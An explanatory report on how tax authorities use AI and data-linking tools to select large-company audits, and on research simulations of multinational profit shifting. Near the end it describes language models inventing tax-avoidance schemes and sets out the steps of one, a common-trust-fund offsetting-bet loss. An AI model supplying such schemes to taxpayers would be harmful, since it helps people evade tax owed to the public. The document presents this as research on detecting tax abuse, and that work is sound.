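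Even countries that receive country-by-country reports may struggle to use them. The OECD's *TIWB Annual Report 2026* (2026) finds that many developing countries still lack the systems to receive and analyse them. It covers a joint OECD and United Nations programme that sends experienced tax inspectors to developing countries. The programme has so far helped only Nigeria and Peru with country-by-country reports. Peruvian officials, supported by Mexico and the United Kingdom, began using what they had learned on real audit cases in 2025. The Addis Tax Initiative's *CbCR Analysis and Capacity Building for ATI Partner Countries* (2025) describes a separate project that helped Benin, Ghana, Tanzania and Zambia use the data to assess company risk.

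## Which AI tools do tax authorities use on large companies, and who builds them?

The ratio tests in the OECD handbook compare pairs of figures chosen by people. The IRS's Line Anomaly Recommender, which staff have used since March 2021, takes in a whole corporate tax return and works out from other returns how its figures normally relate to each other. It is probably the best documented AI tool that any tax authority uses on companies. Most of the public detail comes from *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS.

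### Scoring a return line by line

The Line Anomaly Recommender estimates a value for every line of a return from the other lines, then compares each estimate with what the company reported. It uses the difference to give the line a risk score, and it also scores the return as a whole.

Suppose the headphone distributor is an American company with $120 million of assets. It reports sales of $500 million and a cost of $435 million for the headphones it sold. Among companies with similar sales, wages, rent and inventory, the cost of goods is usually about 82% of sales. The tool would therefore predict a cost of $410 million, which is $25 million less than the company reported.

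Whether that gap is large depends on how closely such companies usually follow the pattern. If their returns typically land within $10 million of the estimate, the distributor's gap is at least two and a half times the usual one and deserves a high score. If they typically miss by $30 million, the gap means little. TIGTA blacked out much of the technical detail in the public version of its report, so this is only one sensible way the gap might be turned into a score.

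The $25 million is not an adjustment, because nobody has checked whether the companies behind the 82% are suitable comparables.

The method could also miss some profit shifting when the practice is widespread. If many distributors of this size also bought from low-tax affiliates at inflated prices, the usual share might be 86% instead of 82%. The tool's estimate would then be $430 million, and the gap would shrink to $5 million. How serious this problem is depends on which data the tool learns from, and the list of sources is among the blacked-out passages.

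### What the Line Anomaly Recommender is for

The tool covers corporations with $10 million to $250 million in assets, so it could score the American subsidiary of a foreign group but not most companies that people think of as multinationals. The IRS's large business division uses it to find returns for new examiners, who seem unlikely to be assigned transfer pricing cases because these need an economist and can take years.

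The tool selects returns for review but does not open audits. IRS staff called classifiers review those returns without seeing the scores, and the IRS sometimes also applies filters for particular issues. Returns identified as high risk in this process become available to audit teams, which take them when they have room.

The tool scores each line, but managers told TIGTA that a line's score does not translate into an issue to examine. In the headphone example, a high score on the cost of goods could reflect a transfer price, an accounting error or an unusual product. A related IRS model for individual tax returns does send the examiner its top three issues, and the examiner can drop some or add others.

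The IRS's research office built the Line Anomaly Recommender with experts from the large business division and an outside contractor. The office spent $3.9 million on two contracts between September 2018 and September 2021, and the division took over the tool in October 2021. The IRS runs it at least twice for each tax year because some companies' financial years do not follow the calendar. To reduce bias, the tool uses every return in the relevant size class instead of a sample.

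For choosing training cases, the tool replaced an older scoring system that had learned from the results of past audits. The new tool uses only the most recent returns. This helps it keep up with changes in tax law and business, since audits of large companies take more than a year on average and their results are always somewhat out of date. However, it gets no feedback on whether the returns it flagged were wrong. TIGTA recommended feeding audit results back into the IRS's models and, where appropriate, combining several algorithms, for example by adding one that detects unusual trends over several years. The IRS agreed to the first recommendation, subject to staffing, and said it already combined algorithms where that made sense.

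### From 1,617 partnerships to 82 audits

A second IRS model, Large Partnership Compliance, covers much bigger businesses. US partnerships generally pay no income tax themselves and pass their profits on to their partners. Those partners may be other partnerships, so an auditor may have to trace a transaction through several tiers and thousands of partners to find whoever owes the tax. Few of these large partnerships had been audited before.

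For tax year 2021, the IRS first identified 1,617 businesses as large partnerships. The model then searched all their returns, including the supporting forms and schedules, for outliers such as unusually high expenses. The public version of the report describes only this data science half of the work, although TIGTA mentions elsewhere that subject matter experts contributed.

The IRS sent 150 returns to classifiers and eventually selected 82 returns for audit, about 5% of the original population. Three of the 82 were not among the 150, and the public report does not explain how the IRS chose them. The 82 partnerships have average assets of more than $10 billion.

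The model looks for risks in partnership tax, general income tax and accounting, and international tax. Only the last is likely to involve profit shifting, and the IRS has not published how many of the 82 audits concern it. The IRS tested the model before using it but did not run a pilot. It has also been reviewing a sample of returns that the model classified as free of risk, which can reveal what the model missed in a way that audits of flagged returns cannot.

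A contractor began work on the model in October 2020 because the large business division did not have enough staff to do the work itself. The most recent contract cost $4.7 million and ended in December 2024, when the division took over maintenance. The division had hired data scientists for this, but staff cuts followed within months, in 2025.

### The largest corporations

Much less is public about how the IRS chooses among corporations with more than $250 million of assets, which include the multinationals with the most profit to shift. The IRS audits many of the largest of these corporations through its Large Corporate Compliance program. Federico and Marshall (2026), in *How Changes At The IRS Will Affect Tax Controversy In 2026*, expect it to keep opening routine audits under this program, using "its data analytics tools to evaluate risk". Both are former trial attorneys in the Justice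 Department's tax division who now represent companies. They do not describe how the tools rank companies, and TIGTA did not examine the tools.

The two lawyers expect transfer pricing to stay on the IRS's list of issues, but they think the agency may drop difficult points earlier and start fewer campaigns, which are audits built around a particular issue. Campaigns depend on people for most of the analysis. Before the cuts, the IRS had planned to nearly triple its audit rate for these corporations between tax years 2019 and 2026, which TIGTA now considers unlikely. Accurate ranking matters more when there are fewer auditors, but it cannot make up for a shortage of people able to work a case.

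### Palantir's platforms at the IRS

Besides the scoring models above, the IRS buys software that combines its data so staff can search it. Most of this software comes from Palantir, an American data analysis company known for its military and intelligence work. Palantir has at least two separate systems at the agency, which press reports sometimes treat as one.

The first is the Selection and Analytic Platform, or SNAP. When the IRS (2023) assessed its effect on privacy, staff were using it to search for refund fraud and identity theft. It contained records on more than a million people but, according to the assessment, used no machine learning. The IRS owned the system and Palantir ran it. IRS employees could only read the data, but the contractor's administrators and developers could also change it. The system logged developers' access.

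SNAP has since moved towards audit selection. Fawbush, in *IRS Seeking Increased Use of Palantir's AI and Data Tools*, describes a pilot meant to draw on more than 100 IRS systems and show analysts how taxpayers, companies, assets and transactions are connected. It can use only data that the IRS already holds. According to da Costa, in *Palantir's AI Might Be Deciding If Your Taxes Get Audited*, the work covers disaster relief claims, clean energy credits and gift tax returns, none of which has much to do with multinational groups. Da Costa writes that SNAP will replace the IRS's older scoring methods, while Fawbush thinks it will more likely work alongside them.

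The Intercept's *Palantir Is Helping Trump's IRS Conduct "Massive-Scale" Data Mining* (2026) reports that IRS criminal investigators have used Palantir's other system, Lead and Case Analytics, since 2018, and that the agency has paid more than $130 million for it. The system connects tax returns with bank statements, financial intelligence reports and records of who called or emailed whom. American Oversight, the campaign group that obtained the contract documents, objects to a private contractor combining so much personal data with so little transparency. The objection applies less to multinationals, whose transfer pricing disputes are usually civil cases about company records.

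Still, transfer pricing teams share the underlying problem. They need a company's return, old audit files, country-by-country report and dealings with foreign affiliates in one place, and these are probably in different systems. 404 Media's *Here Is the Contract for Palantir's Super API for the IRS* describes plans for a single software layer that would let staff reach the agency's scattered databases. The plans concern financial crime. A similar system for the IRS's large business division would probably help auditors more than another risk score.

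The *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan* puts spending on compliance systems at $165 million in 2025 and an estimated $179 million in 2026. The IRS's primary fraud detection system uses machine learning to find anomalies, but its main purpose is to stop false refund claims by individuals.

### How record linking works

The UK tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), has used its Connect system to combine data since 2010. Connect checks taxpayers' records against information from banks, credit card companies, the company register, the land registry and social media, according to Crowe's *HMRC's AI ambitions*. To do this, it must match records that belong to the same taxpayer, which is difficult because one company can appear under slightly different names and separate reference numbers in the records for VAT, payroll and corporation tax.

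HMRC wrote its own matching tool and put it into use in November 2023. According to HMRC's contract notice *UCR Entity Resolution* (2025), the tool could match individuals by name, address, date of birth and tax number, but could not handle sole traders, partnerships and companies. HMRC decided that extending and running it would cost too much. In September 2024, the London software company Quantexa began a two-year, £2 million contract to replace it.

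The notice does not describe Quantexa's method, but the standard way to link records has a few steps. Suppose the headphone distributor is British and HMRC has a corporation tax record for "Larkfield Audio (UK) Limited" and a VAT record for "LARKFIELD AUDIO LTD".

The software first puts the names in the same case, removes "Limited" and "Ltd", and writes addresses and dates in one format. It then compares only records that share something, such as the first letters of the name or part of the postcode, because two million companies in each system make four trillion possible pairs.

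For each remaining pair, the software estimates the odds that both records belong to the same company. In an invented example, there are two million VAT records and every company appears once in each system. A corporation tax record then has one true match among the VAT records, so the odds for a random pair are about 1 to 2 million. The software raises or lowers these odds depending on whether the two records agree on each field. A field counts for more if records of the same company usually agree on it and records of different companies rarely do.

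| Evidence | Pairs for the same company | Pairs for different companies | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar names | 90% | 1 in 10,000 | multiplied by 9,000 |
| Same postcode | 80% | 1 in 10,000 | multiplied by 8,000 |
| Different date of incorporation | 2% | nearly all | divided by 50 |

The name and postcode together bring the odds to 36 to 1, or about a 97% chance that the records describe the same company. The different dates lower the odds to 0.72 to 1, or about 42%. The software accepts pairs above one cut-off, rejects those below another, and sends those in between to a person. This pair would probably go to a person, who might discover that Larkfield Audio (UK) and Larkfield Audio are sister companies in the same office.

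Multinational groups produce many such cases, because their companies often share a name, an address and directors. The calculation above treats the name and the postcode as independent evidence, but for sister companies they are not. If the software wrongly merges two sister companies, payments between them look like payments within one company, and officials don't see them. If it wrongly keeps two records of one company apart, an official sees only part of that company's business. Mistakes can also spread, since the software may merge three records because one of them matches the other two.

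After the software sorts the records into companies, it links the companies through owners, directors, addresses or payments to form a network that an official can search. HMRC wants the network to show "complex corporate structures", including groups that pay capital gains tax through one legal entity and VAT through another.

### The £175 million Quantexa contract

In May 2026, HMRC greatly expanded the arrangement through a ten-year partnership with Quantexa, worth £175 million, to connect HMRC's data and help it identify tax at risk (Quantexa, 2026). The contract runs to March 2034, and HMRC can extend it by up to two years, according to Bloomberg Tax's *HMRC Gives Quantexa £175 Million for Tax System, AI Upgrades* (2026). At £17.5 million a year, it costs many times more than the matching contract, but it also covers much more. Engadget's *The UK's tax authority is turning to AI to help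 identify fraud* reports that the work includes tracing payments that taxpayers made under the wrong reference number and correcting honest mistakes.

HMRC's larger system is under contract, but there is no public evidence yet of how it performs. Public descriptions of it focus on fraud rather than profit shifting. City AM's *Quantexa chief says £175m HMRC deal will 'protect taxpayers' money'* describes networks of shell companies and directors behind VAT and payroll fraud. Such fraudsters hide who owns what, whereas a multinational usually discloses its structure and the dispute is about the prices its own companies charge each other.

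Record linking could still help with a group such as the headphone maker. The sister company in the low-tax country may never file a UK return, but the second part of the group's country-by-country report lists it. If HMRC matched that list to its own records, it could see which British companies paid the sister company and compare those payments across several years, which would help it decide where to look.

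### Tools that read documents

There is little public evidence that tax authorities use language models on transfer pricing files. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit body, describes IRS tools that read contract records, job applications and old computer code. Another tool, which analyses past appeals cases in the hope of improving future audits, is more relevant because transfer pricing disputes often end up in appeals. The IRS keeps some of its AI uses from the public, and these could include a tool for transfer pricing files.

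Federico and Marshall report that the IRS already draws regularly on investor calls, press releases, LinkedIn profiles and media interviews when it selects audits, writes information requests and resolves cases. They do not specify how much of the reading is done by software. If the headphone group's chief executive tells investors that its success comes from the designers at headquarters, while the transfer pricing file credits ten people in the low-tax country, an auditor could start by asking about the discrepancy.

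A language model could compare hundreds of such documents with the file and list the contradictions. It could also misread a boast as a statement of fact, or invent a contradiction, so each item would need a quotation and page reference that an official can check. Godoy's pilot on comparables is a similar research prototype.

HMRC is bringing in more general tools. In spring 2026 it was rolling out 29,000 licences for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, according to *HMRC signs £175m Quantexa deal to build "sovereign" AI and data platform* (Horton, 2026). In October it signed a 15-year contract worth up to £2 billion with the American software company Salesforce. The contract includes AI tools for caseworkers and Quantexa's fraud analytics, according to *HMRC hands Salesforce 15-year contract to bring AI into tax services* (Ingham, 2026). A caseworker on a transfer pricing audit might use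 such an assistant to summarise a contract, although none of these announcements mentions transfer pricing.

### What the tools cost

The published prices are hard to compare. Some cover one model, while others cover a platform, its licences and the engineers who run it.

| Tool | Builder | Published cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line Anomaly Recommender | IRS and a contractor | $3.9 million, 2018 to 2021 | In use on mid-sized corporations |
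| Large Partnership Compliance | Contractor, now run by the IRS | $4.7 million for the latest contract, 2022 to 2024 | In use on large partnerships |
| SNAP | Palantir | Up to $11.8 million for January to September 2025 | In use for refund fraud, pilot for audit selection |
| Lead and Case Analytics | Palantir | Over $130 million since 2018 | In use for criminal cases |
| HMRC data linking | Quantexa | £175 million over ten years | Contract signed May 2026 |
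| HMRC caseworker tools | Salesforce | Up to £2 billion over 15 years | Contract signed October 2026 |

These figures suggest that a single scoring model is cheap. The Line Anomaly Recommender cost about a third of what the IRS agreed to pay for SNAP over less than nine months. But the price of a model doesn't include the cost of the clean data it needs. The IRS has estimated that it spends tens of millions of dollars a year on AI, and it told GAO that some uncounted staff costs could add more than 30% to its estimates.

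Bought systems can also become more expensive after the contract is signed. The January 2025 SNAP order was originally worth up to $7.9 million, but a two-month extension raised the maximum by 50%, according to the contract database HigherGov. HigherGov also lists a further Palantir order, for "case selection", that added $2.4 million for three months from July. Once staff depend on a platform, the tax authority is in a weak position to refuse the extra cost.

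### Building against buying

The main argument for buying tools is capacity. A vendor can spread the cost of difficult engineering over many customers, while an in-house product can quickly reach its limits, as HMRC's matching tool did. The US Treasury has also pushed the IRS towards buying commercial tools. Officials now have to justify in writing any purchase that is not a commercial product, and the Treasury's chief information officer told GAO that approved commercial tools would be cheaper than custom models.

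For general tasks such as translation or searching documents, he is probably right. Audit selection is different because no ordinary business needs a model of corporate tax returns. An outside company would have to learn what the IRS already knows about those returns, and the IRS could lose that knowledge when the contract ended. The IRS has already had a smaller loss of this kind, when it cancelled one of its two translation tools without consulting the officials responsible for it. Staff had liked that tool partly because they could improve its glossary of tax terms.

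In 2025 the IRS lost many of the people it needs to build AI tools in-house. Its research office lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, about a tenth of its staff. Half of the technology chief's AI team left and two staffing contracts lapsed, after which the team paused or suspended its support for ten of its 11 projects. The agency also had a hiring freeze. One official told GAO that the IRS might not deploy a model for choosing audits because there might be nobody left to carry them out.

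But the IRS also needs staff to buy tools, and its purchasing office lost more than 40% of its employees between May and June 2025. Other officials then struggled to answer questions about existing contracts because the colleagues who understood the technical details had left. One contract, for the licences behind a data warehouse that supports several AI tools, could be renewed for only six months at a time.

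The two approaches overlap. About 80% of the IRS's AI uses involve some contracting, including both of its models for large businesses. Who builds a tool may matter less than whether the tax authority employs enough people who understand it to run, question and replace it. By that test, the arrangement for large partnerships was sensible. A contractor built the model, and the IRS hired data scientists and then took it over, though just before the cuts.

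A third option is to share tools. Tax authorities in many countries analyse the same country-by-country reports, and the OECD's TREAT software saves each of them from writing its own ratio tests. Sharing suits data in a common format, so it works less well for national tax returns, whose lines differ from one country to the next.

### Explanations and contract terms

An auditor needs to know why a tool flagged a company, and a court may too. The Line Anomaly Recommender could in principle produce a simple explanation, such as "cost of goods is $25 million above the estimate". For a network of linked companies, the explanation can be a list of the records behind each link. Quantexa's chief executive, Vishal Marria, told City AM that the platform's work is fully auditable and explainable enough for legal proceedings. He also said that it runs inside HMRC's own environment and that HMRC remains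 in control of the data. These are a vendor's claims, and HMRC could rely on them more if its contract lets it check them.

A tax authority that owns its software can also keep poor records on it. TIGTA later reviewed five IRS tools that help choose cases, all of which draw on one IRS data warehouse. Four had no documents showing that anyone had tested the quality of the data, and two had no written assessment of their effects, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. On the warehouse's web page, the IRS advises staff not to use its data in place of the source systems for operational decisions. The IRS introduced a standard process for checking data in July 2026 and promised to finish the missing assessments by November.

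A contract should at least disclose that the product contains AI. IRS officials did not know that ID.me, a company that verifies taxpayers' identities, used AI. The White House budget office has since told agencies to require vendors to disclose AI where appropriate. In 2025, the IRS's procurement staff were still waiting for Treasury guidance on this requirement. They had not searched their existing contracts for AI, although one official who had tested a keyword search thought it was feasible.

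For audit selection, a tax authority needs more than disclosure. It should also be able to see the reasons for each flag and test the tool on old cases with known outcomes. The vendor should have to warn the authority before changing the model. The authority also needs the right to take its data, including the links between companies, when the contract ends. Without those links, a new supplier would have to redo the matching, and officials could not reconstruct why they had treated two companies as one group.

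In a competition for tools that detect deliberate tax evasion, HMRC paid suppliers to build prototypes before the final tender. HMRC's *Stage 3 Pilot* (2025) records one award intended to help the authority refine its requirements, worth about £280,000 compared with £175 million for the larger contract. This approach would also suit transfer pricing, where it is not yet clear what a good tool would do.

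### How many tools there are, and how many are secret

The IRS reported 10 uses of AI in August 2022. Its internal inventory listed 126 in June 2025 and, according to ExecutiveGov, 225 in December 2025. Each use is one application of AI to one task, and the list includes chatbots and meeting summaries as well as audit models. In June 2025, 43 of the 126 uses were for tax compliance and fraud detection, and 18 of those 43 were in operation.

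Part of the growth comes from how the uses were counted. GAO found that the IRS had started 43 of them before August 2022 but did not list them until 2023 or later. Changes in the government's definition of AI also added and removed entries. Even so, the IRS started 84 of the 126 uses between June 2022 and June 2025, so most of the increase up to that point came from new uses.

The IRS kept just over half of the June 2025 list from the public because it had marked 65 uses as sensitive or as research exempt from reporting. That left 61 it could publish, and GAO (2026) gives details of 57 in a supplement. The Treasury's next public inventory also had 61 IRS uses, up from 49 a year earlier, according to the news site FedScoop. If that inventory and the internal list of 225 counted uses in the same way, the public inventory covered just over a quarter of the total.

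Tax authorities have a good reason to keep their tools' thresholds secret. If companies knew exactly how far a figure could stray before the Line Anomaly Recommender flagged it, their advisers could keep figures just inside the limit. This does not justify hiding that a tool exists, what kind of company it covers or who built it. The IRS has published all three for the Line Anomaly Recommender without obvious harm.

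Even the internal inventory omitted several tools that criminal investigators use to gather online information, partly because officials did not realise that the rules applied. GAO found at least one problem in 62 entries. More than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit, and one entry combined three different uses of a model for selecting audits. The team that checks the inventory had lost more than three-quarters of its staff and suspended its quality reviews in early 2025. The National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* proposes that the Treasury publish the inventory at regular intervals or keep a visible history of every change, so that outsiders can see when a tool is added or removed.

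## Can AI simulate how a multinational would shift its profits?

A profit-shifting simulation starts from tax rates, legal rules and an assumption about what the group is trying to maximise, usually profit after tax, and works out what the group would do. Unlike tools such as the Line Anomaly Recommender, which score returns that companies have already filed, it doesn't need a return, so officials could run one on a law that parliament has not passed yet.

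There is no public evidence that any tax authority uses AI to simulate how a particular multinational would shift its profits. Governments use economic models to forecast how much a tax change will raise, and some of these account for profit shifting, but they generally consist of ordinary equations rather than AI. The OECD's revenue estimates for the global minimum tax, for example, assume that multinationals shift less profit as the gap between tax rates narrows. The IRS and the UK's Cabinet Office have AI tools that simulate fraud or look for weaknesses in new policies, but these tools don't seem to cover profit shifting. The other AI simulations in this section are research prototypes, and none uses real tax returns.

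### A model with one unknown number

In an invented model, a group can move profit from a country that taxes it at 25% to one that taxes it at 5%. Moving *s* million saves 20% of *s* in tax. Paying advisers, running a sister company and risking an audit and a penalty cost the group 0.002 times *s* squared, in millions. Shifting 10 million therefore costs 0.2 million, but shifting 100 million costs 20 million, which is as much as it saves.

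The group keeps shifting profit until the next million costs as much as it saves. Each extra million saves 0.2 million in tax and costs 0.004 million for every million already shifted, so the group stops at 50 million. By then it has saved 10 million in tax and spent 5 million, for a gain of 5 million. If a minimum tax raises the low rate to 15%, each extra million saves only 0.1 million, so the group stops at 25 million and gains 1.25 million.

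The weak point is the 0.002 figure, which nobody observes directly. If the true figure is half as large, the group shifts twice as much profit at either tax rate.

| Low tax rate | Cost parameter | Amount shifted | Group's net gain | Tax lost by the 25% country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.002 | 50 million | 5 million | 12.5 million |
| 15% | 0.002 | 25 million | 1.25 million | 6.25 million |
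| 5% | 0.001 | 100 million | 10 million | 25 million |
| 15% | 0.001 | 50 million | 2.5 million | 12.5 million |

A finance ministry that used 0.002 would forecast that the minimum tax brings back 6.25 million. With 0.001 it would forecast 12.5 million.

Economists estimate the cost of shifting profits from how reported profits respond to tax rate changes. Suppose the low rate rose from 5% to 10%, and the group then reported 12.5 million more profit in the 25% country. A cost parameter of 0.002 would fit exactly. But if half of the increase came from strong headphone sales, the correct parameter would be 0.004.

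The minimum tax halves the amount shifted in both cases in the table, whatever the value of the parameter, because it halves the gap between the rates. But this result depends on the decision to square *s*. If the cost rose with the cube of *s*, and the group still shifted 50 million before the minimum tax, the tax would cut that only to about 35 million.

Research of this kind often uses squared costs, partly because they make the algebra easy. *The Global Minimum Tax, Investment Incentives and Asymmetric Tax Competition* (2024) uses a squared cost, and its model also lets the group decide how much to invest in each country, which the invented model leaves out. The paper does not distinguish between inflated prices, royalties and loans. When the gap in tax rates is large enough, the company in the high-tax country reports no taxable profit.

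For example, the headphone distributor would earn 25 million at arm's length. The invented model predicts that the group shifts 50 million, which would leave the distributor with no profit to report, but the distributor actually reported 5 million.

### The cheapest route through tax treaties

The simple model treats profit shifting as one amount moving between two countries. A real group can also choose which countries the money passes through on its way to the parent company. The subsidiary's country may tax its profit and then the dividend it sends abroad, and the parent's country may tax the dividend when it arrives. Treaties between pairs of countries reduce these taxes by different amounts, so sending the dividend through a third country can lower the total tax, a practice called treaty shopping.

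In an invented example, a subsidiary earns 100, pays 25 in corporate tax, and sends the remaining 75 to its parent as a dividend. The subsidiary's country taxes the dividend at 15%, so the parent receives 63.75. A treaty with a third country cuts that rate to 5%, and the third country does not tax the dividend on its way in or out. If the dividend goes through the third country, the parent receives 71.25, and the total tax falls from 36.25% to 28.75% of the profit.

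*Optimal Tax Routing* (2017), by van 't Riet and Lejour, who both worked at CPB, the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, finds the lowest-tax route for dividends between each pair of 108 countries. It treats the tax on a dividend between two countries as the distance between them, which gives more than 10,000 distances, and then applies a standard shortest-path algorithm. The method resembles a route planner and involves no machine learning.

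Treaties already cut the tax on direct dividends by about 9 percentage points on average, and the best indirect routes through other countries saved about 6 more. The United Kingdom, Luxembourg, Estonia, the Netherlands and Hungary were on the most low-tax routes, while tax havens with very low corporate tax rates played little part. Together, the intermediate countries collected only about 0.3% of the dividends in tax, since they attract dividends by hardly taxing them.

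Van 't Riet and Lejour also checked their results against real investment. Their measure of how much tax a detour would save helped explain how much companies in one country had invested in another. Few of the other simulations have had a comparable test.

The model covers only dividends, which a company pays out of profit that its own country has already had a chance to tax. Royalties and interest, which are central to profit shifting, can remove profit before it can be taxed there. The data are from 2013, long before the minimum tax. The method can be updated, and van 't Riet and Lejour (2023) later found in *Tax Treaty Shopping and Developing Countries* that developing countries were on average no more likely to lose revenue than others.

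### A program that rediscovered the Double Irish

The closest thing to an AI simulation of a multinational's profit shifting is a prototype that Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025) describe in *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* The prototype looks for whole company structures. The researchers invented an American group that owns a technology patent and earns $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. The group can also set up a company in Bermuda, where it sells nothing.

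Researchers wrote roughly a dozen sets of company and tax rules as computer code. A search program could then set up subsidiaries, license a patent from one company to another, or transfer the patent once. A company that licensed out the patent could charge 90% of the other company's revenue. The program calculated the group's after-tax profit for many combinations of these moves, assuming the group always claimed the largest tax reduction available.

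Every complete structure earned the same revenue in the same countries, so their after-tax profits differed mainly because of how the tax rules treated them. Those profits fell into distinct levels, some far higher than others. Structures at the top level used each of two Dutch legal provisions on payments to low-tax places such as Bermuda almost three times on average, compared with less than once for structures at lower levels.

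A second program looked for what the most profitable structures had in common. It found an Irish company, managed from Bermuda, that licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which licensed it to the rest of the group. This is the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", which real multinationals used to avoid billions of dollars in tax between about 2000 and 2020. Under the prototype's settings, the German company would pay $270 million of its $300 million to the Dutch company, which would pass $243 million on to the Irish one. That would leave $30 million to tax in Germany and $27 million in the Netherlands.

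Of the structures that fitted the description the second program learned, 83% were among the most profitable, but the description seems to have missed about a third of that group. The paper reports the one-third figure as a different measure, but its other scores are consistent only with this reading.

The researchers chose which laws to give the prototype, including the ones the scheme needs, so it rediscovered a known loophole. The 90% royalty was also preset. A real group would have to defend that price under the arm's length principle, a step the prototype skips.

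Studying new laws would require turning far more of the tax code into rules a computer can apply. The researchers had hoped to use language models for this, but even the larger ones made too many mistakes. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o detected a known inconsistency in US tax law with only one of three prompting methods. It concludes that language models can help to write the formal rules, but that a separate program that applies those rules finds contradictions more reliably. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best, so this obstacle may be smaller today.

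### Schemes and audit rules that evolve together

The Double Irish prototype has no auditor, but STEALTH, an older system from MIT, simulates both tax schemes and audits. *Detecting tax evasion* (Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the schemes and audit rules change in response to each other. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, funded STEALTH, according to MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. The published work models partnerships under US law, not multinational groups, although a CSAIL news item presented it as a way to combat tax evasion by corporations.

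The main test used a known scheme called iBOB. In the paper's example, Mr Jones owns most of a hotel through two partnerships. His share is worth $198 and, for tax purposes, cost $119, so he would have a taxable gain of $79 if the hotel were sold. Before the sale, a family trust that he controls buys the stake in the hotel's partnership with a $198 promissory note that it never intends to honour. Under partnership law, the trust can then treat its share of the hotel as having cost $198, and the taxable gain disappears.

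STEALTH starts with 100 random schemes, each a list of transactions, and 100 audit score sheets. A score sheet gives points to suspicious events, such as a sale between two linked partnerships. The points must add up to one, because auditors cannot watch everything equally closely. A scheme does well if it creates a large tax loss and collects few audit points. For example, a loss of 79 and an audit score of 0.25 give a result of 79 × 0.75, or about 59. A score sheet does well when the schemes' results are low. The program copies the best schemes and score sheets with small random changes, and repeats this for 100 generations.

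The researchers ran three experiments, each 100 times:

- When no line on the score sheet could detect iBOB, the schemes found it in 34% of runs. In the others they got stuck on schemes that the score sheets already caught, or kept switching between them.
- When the score sheet had a line for iBOB, no scheme got past the auditors for long.
- When every score sheet had to ignore one type of event, the two sides chased each other indefinitely. A new scheme spread quickly, and the score sheets took longer to catch up.

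The third result resembles what happens when a tax authority closes one loophole and advisers find another, but the researchers added the blind spot to produce this pattern. The experiment therefore shows that the program can reproduce it, but is weak evidence about how fast real auditors adapt. In a further test with a longer chain of partnerships, STEALTH found a variant of iBOB in all 100 runs and did not pick a similar-looking series of transactions that brings no tax benefit.

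STEALTH needs no taxpayer data, so it raises no privacy problem and can look for schemes that nobody has caught before. But it uses a much simplified version of tax law, and to make the search work, the researchers had to limit the available transactions. They had not compared its schemes with real tax returns, and they left payments to other countries for future work. To cover profit shifting, they would have to add foreign tax rules and a way to judge transfer prices.

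### Language models that look for loopholes

Both of these programs need someone to write the law as code first, whereas a language model can read the law as it stands. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested whether such models can understand and invent ways to avoid US tax. They had earlier proposed the idea as Shelter Check, and they gave their test set the same name.

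The collection contains 36 known schemes, of which 29 come from a public IRS list of abusive transactions. Nine of the 36 mainly concern international tax. The IRS keeps its public descriptions vague to avoid handing out instructions, so experts had to work out the steps. Each scheme took at least nine hours. Each scheme's file includes the relevant passages of law, the taxpayer's situation, the goal, the steps and an explanation of why the scheme arguably works.

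In one test, the researchers changed a step in each of 36 schemes so that the scheme could not work. They then asked each model whether the scheme was still arguable, which is roughly the standard for avoiding a penalty on a scheme that the taxpayer has disclosed. The correct answer was always no, but OpenAI's o3 answered yes for 12 schemes, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for 14, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for 20, and Llama 3.3, a simpler model from Meta, for 31. When asked whether the schemes were legally correct, the three stronger models rejected all 36, but the researchers had kept rewriting the broken steps until those models rejected every scheme.

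The models were mediocre at filling in a missing step. The best model got slightly more than half exactly right. Two older models had the harder task of designing a scheme given only the law, the situation and the goal. An expert judged that 11 of the 36 schemes from OpenAI's o1-preview would work, as would 7 of the 36 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

One of the 11 appears to be new. It uses two bets that cancel each other out, made through a common trust fund, which is a pool in which several trusts invest together. Suppose the taxpayer owns 80% of the fund, and one bet loses 100 while the other gains 100. The fund first closes the losing bet, which gives the taxpayer a loss of 80. Other investors then put in money, and the taxpayer's share falls to 20%. When the fund closes the winning bet later in the same year, the taxpayer has a gain of only 20. The taxpayer can deduct a net loss of 60, although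 the two bets together lost nothing. The percentages here are invented, but the steps come from the model. The researchers searched court decisions and IRS documents for the scheme and did not find it.

The models tested date from 2024 and 2025. Current ones are much stronger and would probably succeed more often, though nobody has published a repeat of the test on profit shifting. A more lasting limit is that the researchers left out schemes that rely on uncertainty about an asset's value, because these do not depend on the text of the law. Many transfer pricing disputes are about such uncertainty. A language model might find a gap between the Irish and Dutch definitions of a resident company but be unable to judge whether 4% is a fair royalty for a headphone brand.

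Other researchers use language models to simulate taxpayers. In *LLM Economist* (2025), each simulated worker has an invented biography and decides how much to work, while another model adjusts the income tax schedule. Nobody in that simulation runs a company, and a version with multinationals would have the same problem as the simple model above, because the researchers would have to check that the simulated finance directors react to tax as real ones do.

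### A simulation that assumes AI helps

Moro-Visconti (2026), in *Transfer pricing, tariff-induced risk, and artificial intelligence supervision*, simulates transfer prices inside multinationals. It covers 150 invented groups from 2015 to 2023 and repeats the simulation 1,000 times. Some of the groups' internal deals face tariffs of up to 25%, and each group has a score between 0 and 1 for how well it uses AI to find comparables, spot odd prices and prepare documents. In this simulation, the companies use the AI, not the tax authority.

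In the simulation, tariffs push transfer prices further from the arm's length price, and AI reduces this deviation, especially in subsidiaries at the centre of the group. But the model assumes that AI reduces it, so the results show that the simulation behaves as designed. The article acknowledges this, describing its findings as patterns within an assumed system, and reports no field validation.

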